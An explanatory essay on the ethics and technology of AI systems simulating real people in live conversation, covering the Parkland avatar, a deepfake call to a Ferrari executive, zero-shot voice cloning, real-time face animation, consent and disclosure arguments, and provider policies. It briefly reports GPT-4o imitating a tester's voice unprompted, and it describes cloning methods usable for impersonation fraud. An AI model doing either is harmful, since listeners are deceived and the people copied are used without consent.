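# Rules for AI models asked to simulate real people in live conversation

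## What it means to simulate a real person live

Live simulation means using an AI system to answer in real time as a particular real person, by text, voice or video. On 4 August 2025 the American journalist Jim Acosta, formerly of CNN, talked for about five minutes on his Substack show with a video avatar of Joaquin Oliver. Oliver was one of the 17 people who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and would have turned 25 that day. His parents had built the avatar from things he wrote, said and posted online, according to Semafor's *Jim Acosta interviews AI avatar of Parkland shooting victim*. Its speech was choppy and its face moved little. When Acosta asked for a solution to gun violence, the avatar proposed stronger gun laws, mental health support and community work. It then asked Acosta what he thought of the idea, according to the transcript in Fox News' *Jim Acosta,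 James Carville worry Trump will try to fix 2026 midterms* (2025).

That conversation involved three parties. Oliver was the subject, the real person whom the system simulated. His parents were the requester, the party that asks for the simulation. Acosta was the listener, the person who talks to it. A rule about live simulation has to distinguish these roles because the subject usually has the most at stake and the least chance to object. The subject may be dead or unaware that the conversation is happening.

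One person can hold two of the roles. Someone who asks a chatbot to talk like their late grandmother, and then chats with it, is both requester and listener. At Meta, the subject and the requester are nearly the same. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company is building a photorealistic Zuckerberg for employees to talk to and that Zuckerberg is testing it himself. There can also be no requester. While testing GPT‑4o, a 2024 model that handles speech directly, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model imitated the voice of the person talking to it without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a clip in which the model suddenly says "No!" and continues in a voice much like the tester's.

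### Depiction, style and impersonation

In 2024, before the Acosta interview, families of Parkland victims used AI to recreate their dead relatives' voices in messages calling for gun reform, which they shared with lawmakers. Those messages were depictions, like a portrait or a recorded clip. Their words were fixed, unlike those of the avatar Acosta interviewed. The families could play the messages before sending them, and a lawmaker who talked back got no reply.

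Imitating a style is different from simulating a person. A model that writes a eulogy in the manner of a famous preacher borrows his cadences, but nobody presents the result as the preacher speaking. Style can be controlled in live speech too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes voice agents whose tone, pace and conversational style developers can set with written instructions. Imitation becomes simulation when the requester adds enough of the subject's likeness, the features by which others recognise a person (chiefly face, voice, name and manner), and has the system answer as that person.

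A chatbot can also use a real person's likeness without simulating that person. Nuance Labs, a Seattle startup, released two video chatbots named Emma and Nora in November 2026. Fox (2026) reported in *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* that the company worked with professional actresses and used their faces, voices and performances. Someone who talks to Emma sees and hears a real woman's likeness, but the chatbot answers as Emma. The actress has the same interest in how her face is used as she would in any other case, but the listener is not misled about which real person is talking.

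Impersonation is a simulation meant to make the listener believe that the subject is really present or speaking. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number about a secret acquisition. The profile picture showed the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive then got a phone call in a voice with Vigna's southern Italian accent. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the call, that the executive noticed faint mechanical intonations and asked the caller to name a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and that the caller then hung up.

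It is unclear from that account whether software composed the caller's answers. A fraudster may have been talking through a voice converter, a program that changes one speaker's voice into another's as they talk. Voice converters are fast enough for a phone call. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes one that processes sound in 20-millisecond slices without waiting for later audio, so its design adds only 20 milliseconds of delay, not counting computing time. Using a converter isn't strictly live simulation, because a human does the answering, but the listener and the person whose voice was copied are in the same position either way.

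### What identifies a person in each channel

In text, a chatbot identifies the person it simulates mainly by name, as when it signs itself as a living senator. Without the name, manner alone seldom identifies one individual, but facts about the person can, such as a nickname, a shared joke, or an opinion they are known for. This is why the builders of the Oliver avatar wanted his posts, and why Meta's character draws on Zuckerberg's thinking about company strategy as well as his tone.

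A voice can identify someone even when no name is given. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note, matters most, and pitch and rhythm also help. Accent is weaker evidence because millions of people share it. In the Ferrari case, the accent was probably persuasive because the executive already knew from the name and picture whom to expect. Engineers measure how closely two voices match with speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from recordings so that recordings of the same person land close together. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, treated as vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

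Video adds the face and the way it moves, while a still photograph captures only the face. *Avatar V* (2026), a report on a video generation system, argues that single-image methods lack what it calls dynamic identity signals, such as talking rhythm and habitual expressions, and its system uses whole videos of the subject as reference instead. Nuance Labs built similar details into its chatbots, such as a long blink or a slight squint. People who know the subject well are the most likely to notice when these details are missing, because strangers have nothing to compare them with.

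### From a chain of models to full duplex

The older way to build a talking system is to chain three models. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The first ChatGPT Voice worked like this, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that each handover loses information and that the replies are slow and stilted. The chain also needs a turn detector, a small model that guesses when the user has finished speaking. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, call its task unenviable, since guessing too early cuts the user off and guessing too late delays the reply.

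When a live simulation links a language model to a speech synthesiser, the person's identity enters at separate points. Written instructions give the language model a name, a biography and a manner. A recording provides the voice for the synthesiser, and if there is video, a portrait provides the face for the animation. The synthesiser receives only the recording and the text to read, not a name. So a language model that refuses to play a named person doesn't stop a requester who leaves out the name and relies on the cloned voice to identify the person.

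Speech-to-speech models replace the chain of separate models with one network. GPT‑4o took in and produced audio directly. It still waited for the user to stop speaking, but then replied in 320 milliseconds on average and 232 at the fastest, about the pace of human conversation.

Full-duplex models take in the user's audio while they speak, without waiting for turns, so they can murmur "mhmm", stop when interrupted, or stay quiet through a pause. OpenAI released GPT‑Live, its full-duplex model for ChatGPT, on 8 July 2026. The model chooses many times a second whether to speak, stay silent, interrupt or call a tool. It passes harder questions to a larger model (GPT‑5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* documentation, it works only in audio and text. It speaks only in preset voices supplied by OpenAI, which users cannot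 replace with another person's voice. OpenAI describes it as designed "for conversation, not voice impersonation".

That limit is the provider's choice rather than a technical constraint. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a full-duplex model that accepts any voice and any role and was released for download. The model handles three parallel streams: the listener's audio, its own text and its own audio. Before the conversation begins, the requester places a short voice sample in the model's audio stream and then a written role in its text stream, and the model continues in that voice and role. Its speech had a similarity of 0.57 to the sample, compared with 0.00 to 0.10 for four other conversational models, which do not clone voices. The released version reached 0.65 and took about 0.17 seconds to respond when the listener finished a turn.

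The roles in those experiments were mostly customer service agents. For privacy, the team voiced the released version's synthetic training dialogues with synthetic voices instead of samples from real speakers, but it also trained that version on 1,217 hours of real conversations. The mechanism does not distinguish an invented insurance agent from a real one, though. Staying in character over a long conversation is harder. To address this, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CharDuplex*, trained a full-duplex model against a simulated user and rewarded it over many turns of conversation. It scored highest among the open-source models they compared on a test of spoken role-play.

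### Copying a voice from a short recording

A voice clone is a synthetic voice built to match recordings of one real speaker. Older systems had to be trained on hours of that person's speech. Current systems are zero-shot, meaning they copy the voice from a clip supplied with the request, without any training on that speaker.

*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model that can copy a voice from a recorded clip in two ways. The first puts the clip itself into the model's input. An audio codec, a compression program, turns the clip into 15 frames a second with ten codes in each, and these go before the text to be spoken. In training, each passage followed a reference of 1 to 60 seconds from the same speaker, so the model learned to carry over whatever voice came first. The second compresses the clip into a speaker embedding of 192 numbers,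 which takes up a single position in the input. Using the clip preserves rhythm but also room noise. The embedding keeps less but matched the speaker better in the report's tests, scoring 81.2 out of 100, against 69.8 for the clip.

Real second recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8 on that scale, lower than the clones made from embeddings. But the score measures closeness to one clip, and a real voice varies from one recording to the next. Clark and colleagues had also used the same similarity software to reward the model in its last stage of training. The clones' higher score therefore does not mean that they sound more like the speakers than the speakers do. On clips from everyday settings, real speech scored higher, at 79.3 against 77.3 for the clones. The safer reading is that software can no longer reliably tell clones from real speech by similarity alone.

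More audio helps up to a point. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) found that *Alania-2*, a Turkish speech system, worked best with 20 to 30 seconds of reference audio. The model skipped 21.9% of the words when it continued the clip as if it were its own speech, but only 1.7% when it used the clip just as a reference. About two minutes of extra training on one speaker made the voice much more similar to the speaker's than instant cloning did.

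A phone can generate speech fast enough for live conversation. ZONOS3-Mini produces speech in real time on a Pixel 9, with the first sound in under 800 milliseconds, and its smallest tested format takes up 0.66 GB. Anyone can download the model and run it without a provider that could ask who the speaker is.

### Driving a face in real time

Face animation starts from a picture of the subject and a signal that controls how the face moves. The signal can be another person's recorded movement or sound, which suits a live conversation because the system already produces speech. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly released system driven by sound. It takes the shape and look of the face from one portrait and holds them fixed. For each frame of video, a motion model predicts 42 numbers: three for the turn of the head and 39 for the brow, eyes and mouth. It predicts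 five frames at a time, a fifth of a second of video, from the last three seconds of movement and the audio of both people in the conversation. A renderer applies the movement to the portrait. The face keeps moving when nobody is speaking, because a frozen picture would break the illusion of a call.

An avatar has to look as if it is paying attention, so the other speaker's audio matters. Kravtsov and colleagues tested whether avatars respond to that speaker by measuring how much the speaker's speech helps to predict the avatar's movement, after accounting for the avatar's own past movement and the speaker's movement. They found this link in recorded human listeners and in every two-party system they tried, but not in generators that receive only one side of the audio. However, the motion model learned from 926 hours of other people's conversations, so the avatar has the subject's face but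 nods mostly like strangers. Systems with video references try to reproduce the subject's own movements.

AVTR-1 relies on an external voice agent for the words and the voice, so a requester can pair the face with any voice model. Other designs, such as *OmniMate* (2026), generate face and speech together. *OmniMate* works from several reference images and one speech sample, which it refers to throughout a long conversation so that the identity does not drift. Speed is no longer the main obstacle here either, since *LeapTalk* (2026) reports up to 200 frames a second on a single graphics processor. Google now offers business customers a lip-synced face for its speech agent Gemini 3.8 Live, according to Slashdot's *How Believable is Google's New 'Live Avatar' Capability?* (2026). In Nuance Labs' own tests, on 1,785 questions from recorded conversations, the timing of its chatbots' replies overlapped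 with human timing by 89%, compared with 35% for the next closest system.

### What changes for a rule when the simulation is live

Before a recorded clip is released, the requester can play it, the subject can veto it and a moderator can block it. Live speech reaches the listener within a fraction of a second of being generated, so any check on it has to run while the model is speaking. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks of this kind, which can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The listener will already have heard some of what they catch. In a full-duplex system, the written record also lags. Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate messages, which a server has to reconstruct from overlapping speech, and that the newest message stays provisional until one speaker has clearly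 held the floor.

Nobody writes a live simulation's words in advance, so the initial decision about whether to simulate this subject for this requester matters more than it would for a recorded clip. The subject also has to consent without knowing what the simulation will be asked or what it will say, whereas an actor can approve the exact words of a recorded advertisement.

Those replies are new statements in the subject's likeness. Oliver's parents chose the material the avatar was based on, but they did not write its answer on gun laws, and nobody can ask him whether he would have given it. A listener who takes such an answer as evidence of what the subject thinks may be wrong even when everyone has been honest about the avatar.

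A live simulation can respond to its name or to a change of subject, so it also passes a test that people have long relied on to spot a recording. The listener has to check something harder, such as a private fact, during the conversation. The messages to the Ferrari executive asked for "utmost discretion", which discouraged the easiest check, asking a colleague. A live caller can still be questioned, and one question was enough to expose this one, but the executive asked it because the voice had already made him suspicious. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* likewise attributes his doubts to slight inconsistencies in tone, and a better clone would have had fewer.

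## Consent, deception and free expression as reasons to agree or refuse

The call to the Ferrari executive wronged two people. Benedetto Vigna had never agreed to let anyone speak in his voice, and the executive did not know at first that the caller was someone else. Vigna could still object to a copy of his voice that fooled nobody, and the executive could still object to not being told about a copy that Vigna had approved. People have a claim to control whether anyone simulates them, and listeners have a claim to know what they are talking to. These claims rest on different arguments, and a requester who meets one may still fail to meet the other.

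### The subject's claim

People usually object to deepfakes, synthetic recordings of real people, because of the harm they do to a reputation, a bank balance or an election. Plenty of live simulations do no such harm. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that making a deepfake can wrong the subject anyway. Applied to a live conversation, the argument has three premises:

1. People have an interest in being the source of the words and acts that others attribute to them.
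2. A live simulation uses a person's likeness to produce words that the person did not choose.
3. Anyone who does this without permission takes over a decision that belongs to the subject.

It follows that simulating someone without permission wrongs them even if it leaves them no worse off.

Kirkpatrick supports the third premise with the example of a forged cheque. A owes B £50, so B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque to himself for that amount. The debt is real and the sum is correct, but B has still wronged A, because only A was entitled to authorise the payment. If that is right, accuracy doesn't excuse an unauthorised simulation, such as a chatbot that gives the answer a senator would have given but lacks the senator's authority.

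The argument is least secure for simulations that stay private. Kirkpatrick considers a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman, a sexual deepfake that nobody except its maker can ever see or hear about, and holds that making it wrongs the person shown. Story and Jenkins doubted that someone who makes one and keeps it to himself does anything inherently wrong, and Kirkpatrick grants that the two sides reach an "intuition stalemate". The first premise is also shaky here, since the only person who sees the words knows that the subject never said them. The argument is therefore strongest when the simulation uses a face or voice and its output could pass for the subject's own, and it has little force against private text that the reader knows to be invented.

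*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) takes a more permissive view, that deepfakes are morally suspect but not inherently wrong. On this view, a deepfake's morality depends on whether the person would object to how it represents them, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Whether the person would object is a different test from whether they have agreed. A requester can often answer the first question for someone they cannot reach, and sometimes for someone who has died.

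### The listener's claim

The case for telling the listener runs like this:

1. People decide what to reveal, believe and do partly by whom they think they are talking to.
2. A convincing simulation attracts the trust that the real person would.
3. A listener who does not know about the simulation gives that trust on a false basis, which the requester could have corrected.

The requester should tell the listener that they are talking to a simulation before the listener relies on the conversation. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who call simulations of real people "digital duplicates", give the example of a copy of your doctor telling you that you have cancer. You would take the news more seriously if you thought your doctor was speaking. Even if the news were true, you would have accepted it for the wrong reason.

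The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the second premise in its strongest form. He had argued for decades that people make sense of many systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, a habit he called the intentional stance. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic* he warned of "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, quotes his view that the habit is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts" when something talks sensibly. Dennett wanted the law to ban both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He also wanted devices to detect them by a hidden mark, much as a printed pattern protects banknotes, according to *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

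Danaher set out Dennett's reasoning on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. Dennett held that anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom should be banned, and that counterfeit people threaten both. They make everyone doubt whom they are talking to, and they let the companies that own them exploit misplaced trust. Overwhelmed citizens may then stop checking and become passive, while democracy needs them informed and active. Danaher objects that this argument works only if harmful uses far outweigh helpful ones such as tutoring, an assumption that may be too pessimistic. He also suspects that educated people fear the technology because it erodes their own advantages. That suspicion has no bearing on whether Dennett was right, and Danaher concedes that it does not answer the worries about manipulation.

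Some readers of Daily Nous accused Dennett of inconsistency, asking why a chatbot is a counterfeit person if it is useful to treat it as though it had beliefs. Another reader answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. The dispute matters less for live simulation, because someone who wrongly thinks they are talking to their doctor has reason to complain whether or not the software has a mind.

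The comparison with money is more instructive than Dennett made it. Schliesser doubts that counterfeiting did society much harm, and thinks it mainly hurt the sovereign, who lost a lever of power. In a comment on Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall distinguished coins made from cheap metal, which cheat whoever accepts them, from coins made of the right metal outside the king's mint, which cheat only the king. Dennett's ban would treat impersonations and open but unauthorised simulations as the same crime. An impersonation is like the first kind of coin, because the listener takes it for something it isn't. An open simulation that the subject never authorised is like the second, because everyone knows what they are getting but the wrong person issued it.

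### Crossing the two claims

Answering yes or no to each claim gives four kinds of request. The grid below shows five examples, one of them twice.

| | The listener knows | The listener does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The subject consents | A person's own clone answers their calls and says what it is | The same clone answers without saying so |
| The subject has not consented | Rehearsing a pay talk with one's boss by text; a spoken parody of a sitting politician; a chatbot of a dead parent who left no instructions | A video double of a finance chief in a meeting |

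When the subject consents and the listener knows it is a simulation, a model should normally agree, though some objections remain. Nyholm asks whether copies make particular people less scarce and so less valuable, both in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024) and in earlier work with Danaher. The philosopher Benjamin Lange extends that question to groups and what holds them together. These are reasons for a person to hesitate before making a copy, but weak reasons for a model to override someone who has decided to make one. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer, replied to Danaher and Nyholm that his copy could do his job while he travelled to the Galapagos, though he assumed for the sake of argument that the copy would not misrepresent him.

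If the listener doesn't know they are talking to a simulation, the subject's consent doesn't justify the deception, because the subject can't waive the listener's claim not to be deceived. Often the subject is the one doing the deceiving. Telling the listener is an easy way to fix this.

A request to simulate a real person without their consent, and without telling the listener that it is a simulation, is a request for impersonation. The lack of consent and the deception make each other worse, because the listener believes the person said the words, which is what that person has most reason to mind.

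The hard cases are those in which the listener knows and the subject has not agreed. Danaher and Nyholm's "minimally viable permissibility principle", which they introduced in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2024, does not settle them. A digital duplicate is permissible, on their principle, if five conditions hold:

- the person copied has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
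- it has at least some positive value;
- people who deal with it know what it is;
- someone has taken appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
- the situation does not call for the real person's presence.

Two of the five conditions are the sides of the grid. Under the principle, a duplicate that meets all five is permissible, but one that lacks consent may or may not be. Citing the principle as a ban on simulating people without consent is therefore a misreading.

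### Five requests

An employee asks a chatbot to play their boss by text so they can practise asking for a pay rise. The simulation deceives nobody, because the only person reading it is the one who requested it. Danaher and Nyholm discuss a similar case, asking why someone may throw darts at a picture of their boss but may not build a digital copy of the boss for the same purpose. They answer that the copy would be hard to keep private and would take more personal data. Neither is a strong objection to a text rehearsal. The employee already knows how the boss argues about budgets, and could tell a friend who agreed to play the part. A leaked transcript would reveal only the employee's guesses about the boss.

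A model should agree to play an employee's boss so the employee can practice a conversation, but it should warn that its guesses may be poor. *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* (Zohny, 2025) describes research by Park and colleagues that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the participants' questionnaire answers about as well as the participants matched their own earlier answers. An employee's summary of a boss contains much less information than such an interview. If the employee uploads a recording and asks for the boss's voice, cloning it would add little to the practice, and the employee could use the clone to impersonate the boss in a call to the payroll department.

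Listeners know they are hearing a parody only while the joke is obvious. They have to recognise the politician and also that the politician isn't speaking. A human impressionist achieves both by exaggerating, but a faithful voice clone makes the politician easier to recognise and the joke harder to spot. In live conversation, unlike in a written sketch, someone can ask the model a sober question about tax. The model may then give a sober answer in the politician's voice, which is no longer parody. A model can reasonably agree to exaggerate the politician's manner in a preset voice and refuse to clone the politician's voice.

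Whether a model should act as a clone that answers its owner's calls depends on whether the clone identifies itself at the start. If it does, the model has little reason to refuse. Danaher and Nyholm would still object to some uses, and they imagine someone too busy to talk to their spouse in the evenings who sends a copy instead. Disclosure does not solve this problem, because the spouse wanted the attention of a particular person. But a provider is badly placed to judge which calls are like this, and the person who set up the clone can fairly be held responsible for them.

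A grieving child who builds a chatbot from a parent's letters knows that the parent is dead. The risk comes from whoever runs the service. Researchers at the University of Cambridge describe a scenario in which a chatbot of someone's grandmother starts suggesting food deliveries in her voice and style. The relative feels they have disrespected her memory and wants to switch the chatbot off in a meaningful way, but the company has never considered how to do that. One of the researchers, Tomasz Hollanek, warns that people who bond strongly with such simulations are especially vulnerable to manipulation. So a model has grounds to agree to simulate the parent, provided nobody uses the simulation to sell things and the child can end it.

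The video double of the finance chief is the clearest case for refusal, because staff who are deceived by it may carry out its instructions. The details can change the answer. If the chief wants a double to sit through a dull meeting, the chief has consented and need only tell colleagues. If the company wants to test whether staff can spot a fraud, the chief can agree beforehand and the staff can be told afterwards. But a fraudster would give the model the same explanation. In the pay rehearsal, the model can see from the set-up that the listener knows the person is simulated, whereas here it has only the requester's word that the chief has agreed and that staff will be told.

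### Simulating someone without asking

The main argument against requiring consent is that it would let people veto how others portray them. Biographers and playwrights do not need the permission of living politicians, and the people keenest to refuse are often those who most deserve scrutiny. Mockery that the subject has permitted is a poor substitute for unapproved satire. It can be closer to advertising, as it was with videos of the influencer and boxer Jake Paul. He let the public make them with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and joked about suing people who showed him in absurd situations. Rosenberg reports in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that Paul then announced he was an investor in OpenAI, and that the videos passed a billion views in six days.

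Long-dead figures cannot consent to being simulated, but the educational benefit can be real. A student can interrupt a simulated John Stuart Mill and press him on an objection. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* notes growing support for some deepfakes, including those made for education and activism. Anna Strasser, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained a chatbot, DigiDan, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, with his consent, and asked it and Dennett the same ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett did better than chance at telling the answers apart, but the chatbot sometimes fooled them, even though it ran on GPT-3, which is several generations old. Beginners, who have the most to gain from a simulated philosopher, would be far less likely to notice its mistakes.

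The case for private rehearsal is that people are free to imagine an argument with their boss and to write it down, so it is hard to see why a program should not be allowed to write it for them. Kirkpatrick answers that a fantasy stays in the mind, whereas a deepfake extracts and reuses data that identify the subject. That answer works for a cloned face but is much weaker against a few paragraphs of dialogue. Kirkpatrick himself exempts drawings and other artistic depictions, which interpret a person without manufacturing their presence.

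A better reply from critics of the free expression argument is that a live simulation speaks as its subject, in sentences no person wrote, whereas a biographer writes about the subject and answers for the work. It is therefore less clear whose expression a refusal would suppress. A requester who devises a satirical premise and steers the conversation is plainly expressing something, but a company that puts an open-ended copy of a living actor online for strangers is expressing very little. Requesters also lose little when a model offers an adequate substitute. An invented minister will do for most political comedy, and "Mill argued that..." will do for most lessons. But satire of a particular official needs that official, and a rule that allowed only invented targets would protect the powerful from satire.

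Schliesser warns that fear of deception can lead governments to go too far, and that the surveillance needed to catch every fake may itself damage trust. Requiring proof of permission before a chatbot plays any named person would mean collecting identity documents to let someone rehearse a difficult conversation.

Nyholm has since joined a larger group that weighs such considerations case by case. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) start from harm and proportionality. They treat permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access as values whose weight varies between settings such as medicine and entertainment. This approach suits parody and rehearsal better than a fixed list of conditions, but it gives a model much less guidance when it has only seconds to answer.

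### Whether an estate can consent

Danaher and Nyholm advise getting consent before the person dies. Without it, they think the dead keep some interest in how others use their likeness, and that this interest fades with time. They borrow a rough figure of 70 years from copyright, and allow that research on public figures might justify an exception. The 70 years are better read as the point after which nobody needs a special reason to simulate the person. A ban of that length would rule out nearly every chatbot of a dead parent, since hardly anyone outlives a parent by 70 years.

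An estate may own legal rights in a dead person's likeness. But on Kirkpatrick's argument, consent matters because it comes from the person who will seem to be speaking, and an heir is not that person. Heirs can offer evidence of what the person wanted. They may know that their mother hated being recorded, or that she wanted her grandchildren to hear her stories. They also have their own interests, including money. Few requesters are more sympathetic than Joaquin Oliver's parents, but even their permission could not show that he would have endorsed the avatar's answer on gun laws.

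An estate's refusal should probably carry more weight than its permission, at least in the early decades after a death, because permission adds to the dead person's record while refusal leaves it as it was. OpenAI at first let Sora 2 users depict dead celebrities by default, and they made many demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI and the King estate then announced that representatives could opt out. Rosenberg objects that this leaves families to search the internet for abuses. If refusals carried extra weight for 70 years after a death, the King estate's would do so until 2038, since he died in 1968. An absolute veto would go too far, because a dictator's heirs could then stop a museum from letting visitors question a simulation of him.

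Permission also doesn't settle what happens later. Zohny points out that whoever hosts a copy of a dead person can change it, and could have it promote products or causes that the person opposed. Relatives who keep talking to it may also find that their memories of the person change. The dead person can't object, and the copy can run indefinitely, so an estate that agrees to a simulation should also agree to an end date.

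### Consent to words not yet spoken

Even a living person who agrees to be simulated cannot know everything they are agreeing to, which Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) call the scope problem in *Can AI be Consentful?*. An actor who records a voice for audiobooks cannot foresee every sentence the resulting system might produce, which could include hate speech, a political endorsement or financial advice. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that if consent has to be informed, consent to the recording cannot cover all of these uses.

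People do authorise words they have not seen. A minister lets a press secretary answer questions all afternoon without approving each reply. This works because the secretary has a brief, the minister can correct the record, and the secretary can be dismissed. A simulation needs substitutes for these safeguards, particularly the threat of dismissal. In Kirkpatrick's terms, open-ended consent is like signing a blank cheque. The consent is genuine, but it is sensible to limit it to certain topics and listeners and to rule out promises and payments. Consent that names a purpose and excludes everything else is informed enough to count, even though the exact words are unknown.

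Danaher and Nyholm add that the subject should know who is copying them and why, and should be able to talk to the copy and veto it before anyone else can use it. They would also require fresh consent whenever the copy's form or use changes. In live simulation, this includes replacing the underlying model, which can change the copy's opinions even if its voice and biography stay the same. A trial conversation is useful but covers very little of what the copy might say.

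Consent to being simulated is harder to withdraw than to give. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that once a person's data have shaped a trained model, removing their influence is close to impossible without retraining. This is less of a problem for zero-shot cloning, where the voice comes from a clip supplied with the request. Deleting the clip and any stored embedding stops that service from producing more, but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Zohny notes that someone could interview a simulation at length, record its answers and train an imitation on them, so a usable copy may remain even after the owner switches the simulation off. *Digital twins demand a new social contract*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on Danaher and Nyholm, therefore argues that ethical conditions are not enough without enforceable rights and technical control over the data.

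### How long a disclosure lasts

If a clone says it is an AI only when it introduces itself, anyone who wasn't listening then will miss the disclosure. People join calls late or pass the phone to a colleague, and someone may cut a clip that starts after the introduction. So a system should repeat the disclosure when a new voice joins, and answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether the real person is there, whatever the requester's instructions.

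A listener who heard the disclosure may also stop acting on it. If Dennett was right that experts can hardly resist treating a fluent talker as a person, knowing that it is a machine need not change how the listener responds. This weakens his own proposal of warning marks and every rule that relies on a single notice. Danaher and Nyholm would rather remind people too often than too rarely, at least until social norms settle. But constant reminders would ruin a eulogy or a comic sketch, and listeners would learn to ignore them. Reminders make more sense at moments when a mistaken belief would do harm, such as a request for money, a diagnosis or a promise.

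The wording of the disclosure also matters. A caller who hears only "You are talking to an AI" doesn't know whether the subject agreed to the simulation or stands behind its answers. A more useful disclosure would be "This is an AI version of Maria; she set it up to take messages and cannot be bound by it," because the caller then knows how far to rely on the simulation.

For some listeners, no notice that they are talking to a simulation will work. Danaher and Nyholm consider people with dementia who talk to copies of themselves, and would not allow it if the person cannot keep in mind that the copy is a simulation. The same reasoning applies to a widow with dementia who talks to a simulation of her husband. Reminding her that it is a simulation could mean telling her, each time, that he has died.

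## What providers allow and forbid

A company that offers a model to the public can protect the person being simulated by requiring their consent, protect the listener by requiring disclosure, or do both. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all written rules that touch on live simulation, but they chose differently, so a request that one permits can break another's terms, even though all three were clearly trying to prevent the same frauds.

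### The wording of the rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, contain two relevant bans. The privacy rules forbid using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rules against manipulating people forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

A requester breaks the likeness rule only if the subject has not agreed and the result could pass for the real thing, so either consent or an obviously artificial simulation satisfies it. Because the rule uses the word "could", a requester can break it without fooling anyone or intending to. The impersonation ban is a single word in a list, and OpenAI neither defines it nor exempts parody.

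OpenAI's *Usage policies* have included the likeness rule, in the same words, since at least October 2025. The changes OpenAI lists for the November 2026 version concern other matters, such as training rival models on its outputs.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, restrict the copying of real people with two features, whether or not anyone would be confused. Customers may not use Prompt-to-Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from a written description, to reproduce any person's voice "without express consent and all necessary rights". The same condition applies to reproducing a person's likeness with the models that accept images and video. Telling listeners that a copied voice is AI does not remove the need for consent. Even with consent, Prompt-to-Voice customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. If a third party brings an intellectual property claim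 over such a voice, OpenAI's usual promise to cover the customer does not apply.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, forbids impersonating an individual "(living or dead) without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Google is the only one of the three providers to mention the dead. The rule against impersonation doesn't depend on consent, so it allows a disclosed simulation of someone who objects but forbids a concealed one meant to deceive, even if the person simulated agreed to it. A separate clause forbids using personal data or biometrics "without legally-required consent", so it protects people only where the law requires their consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

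Google's help page on enforcement, titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, is stricter than the policy itself. It gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of a privacy violation, with no mention of disclosure or intent. An openly artificial video of a colleague could therefore seem fine to someone who reads only the policy, but not to someone who reads only the help page. YouTube, which Google owns, goes further. Under its *Impersonation policy*, creators should disclose AI content, but disclosure is "not a free pass to impersonate a person". Its examples of banned content include a video that uses AI to make a famous person seem to be taking part willingly. So a label that is enough under Google's policy when someone generates a simulation may not be enough when they stream it on YouTube.

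Anthropic's undated *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", or to convince people that they are dealing with a human when they are not. It does not prohibit "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The test is whether the audience is misled, and the subject's consent is not part of it here either. Someone simulated openly against their wishes has to rely on Anthropic's general bans on breaking privacy and intellectual property law.

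A second Anthropic rule, on deceptive campaigns, forbids impersonating people to mislead others about "how widely a view is held". Its examples include sockpuppets (fake accounts that one person runs) and fake reviews, so Anthropic was probably thinking of public opinion. But the wording also fits a video meeting in which every colleague is simulated and supports the same payment. Such a meeting creates false social proof, the appearance that several independent people agree when one party controls them all. OpenAI and Google have to address it through their general bans on fraud and deceit.

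The extra words in Anthropic's rule might matter even when the AI is disclosed. Suppose a lobbying group puts chatbots of five well-known economists on a web page, labels each one as artificial, and has all five praise its tax plan. Google's impersonation rule doesn't prohibit this, because the disclosure is explicit. Visitors may still believe that the real economists agree with one another, and Anthropic's wording covers the case if the group intended that.

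### Companies that sell voices

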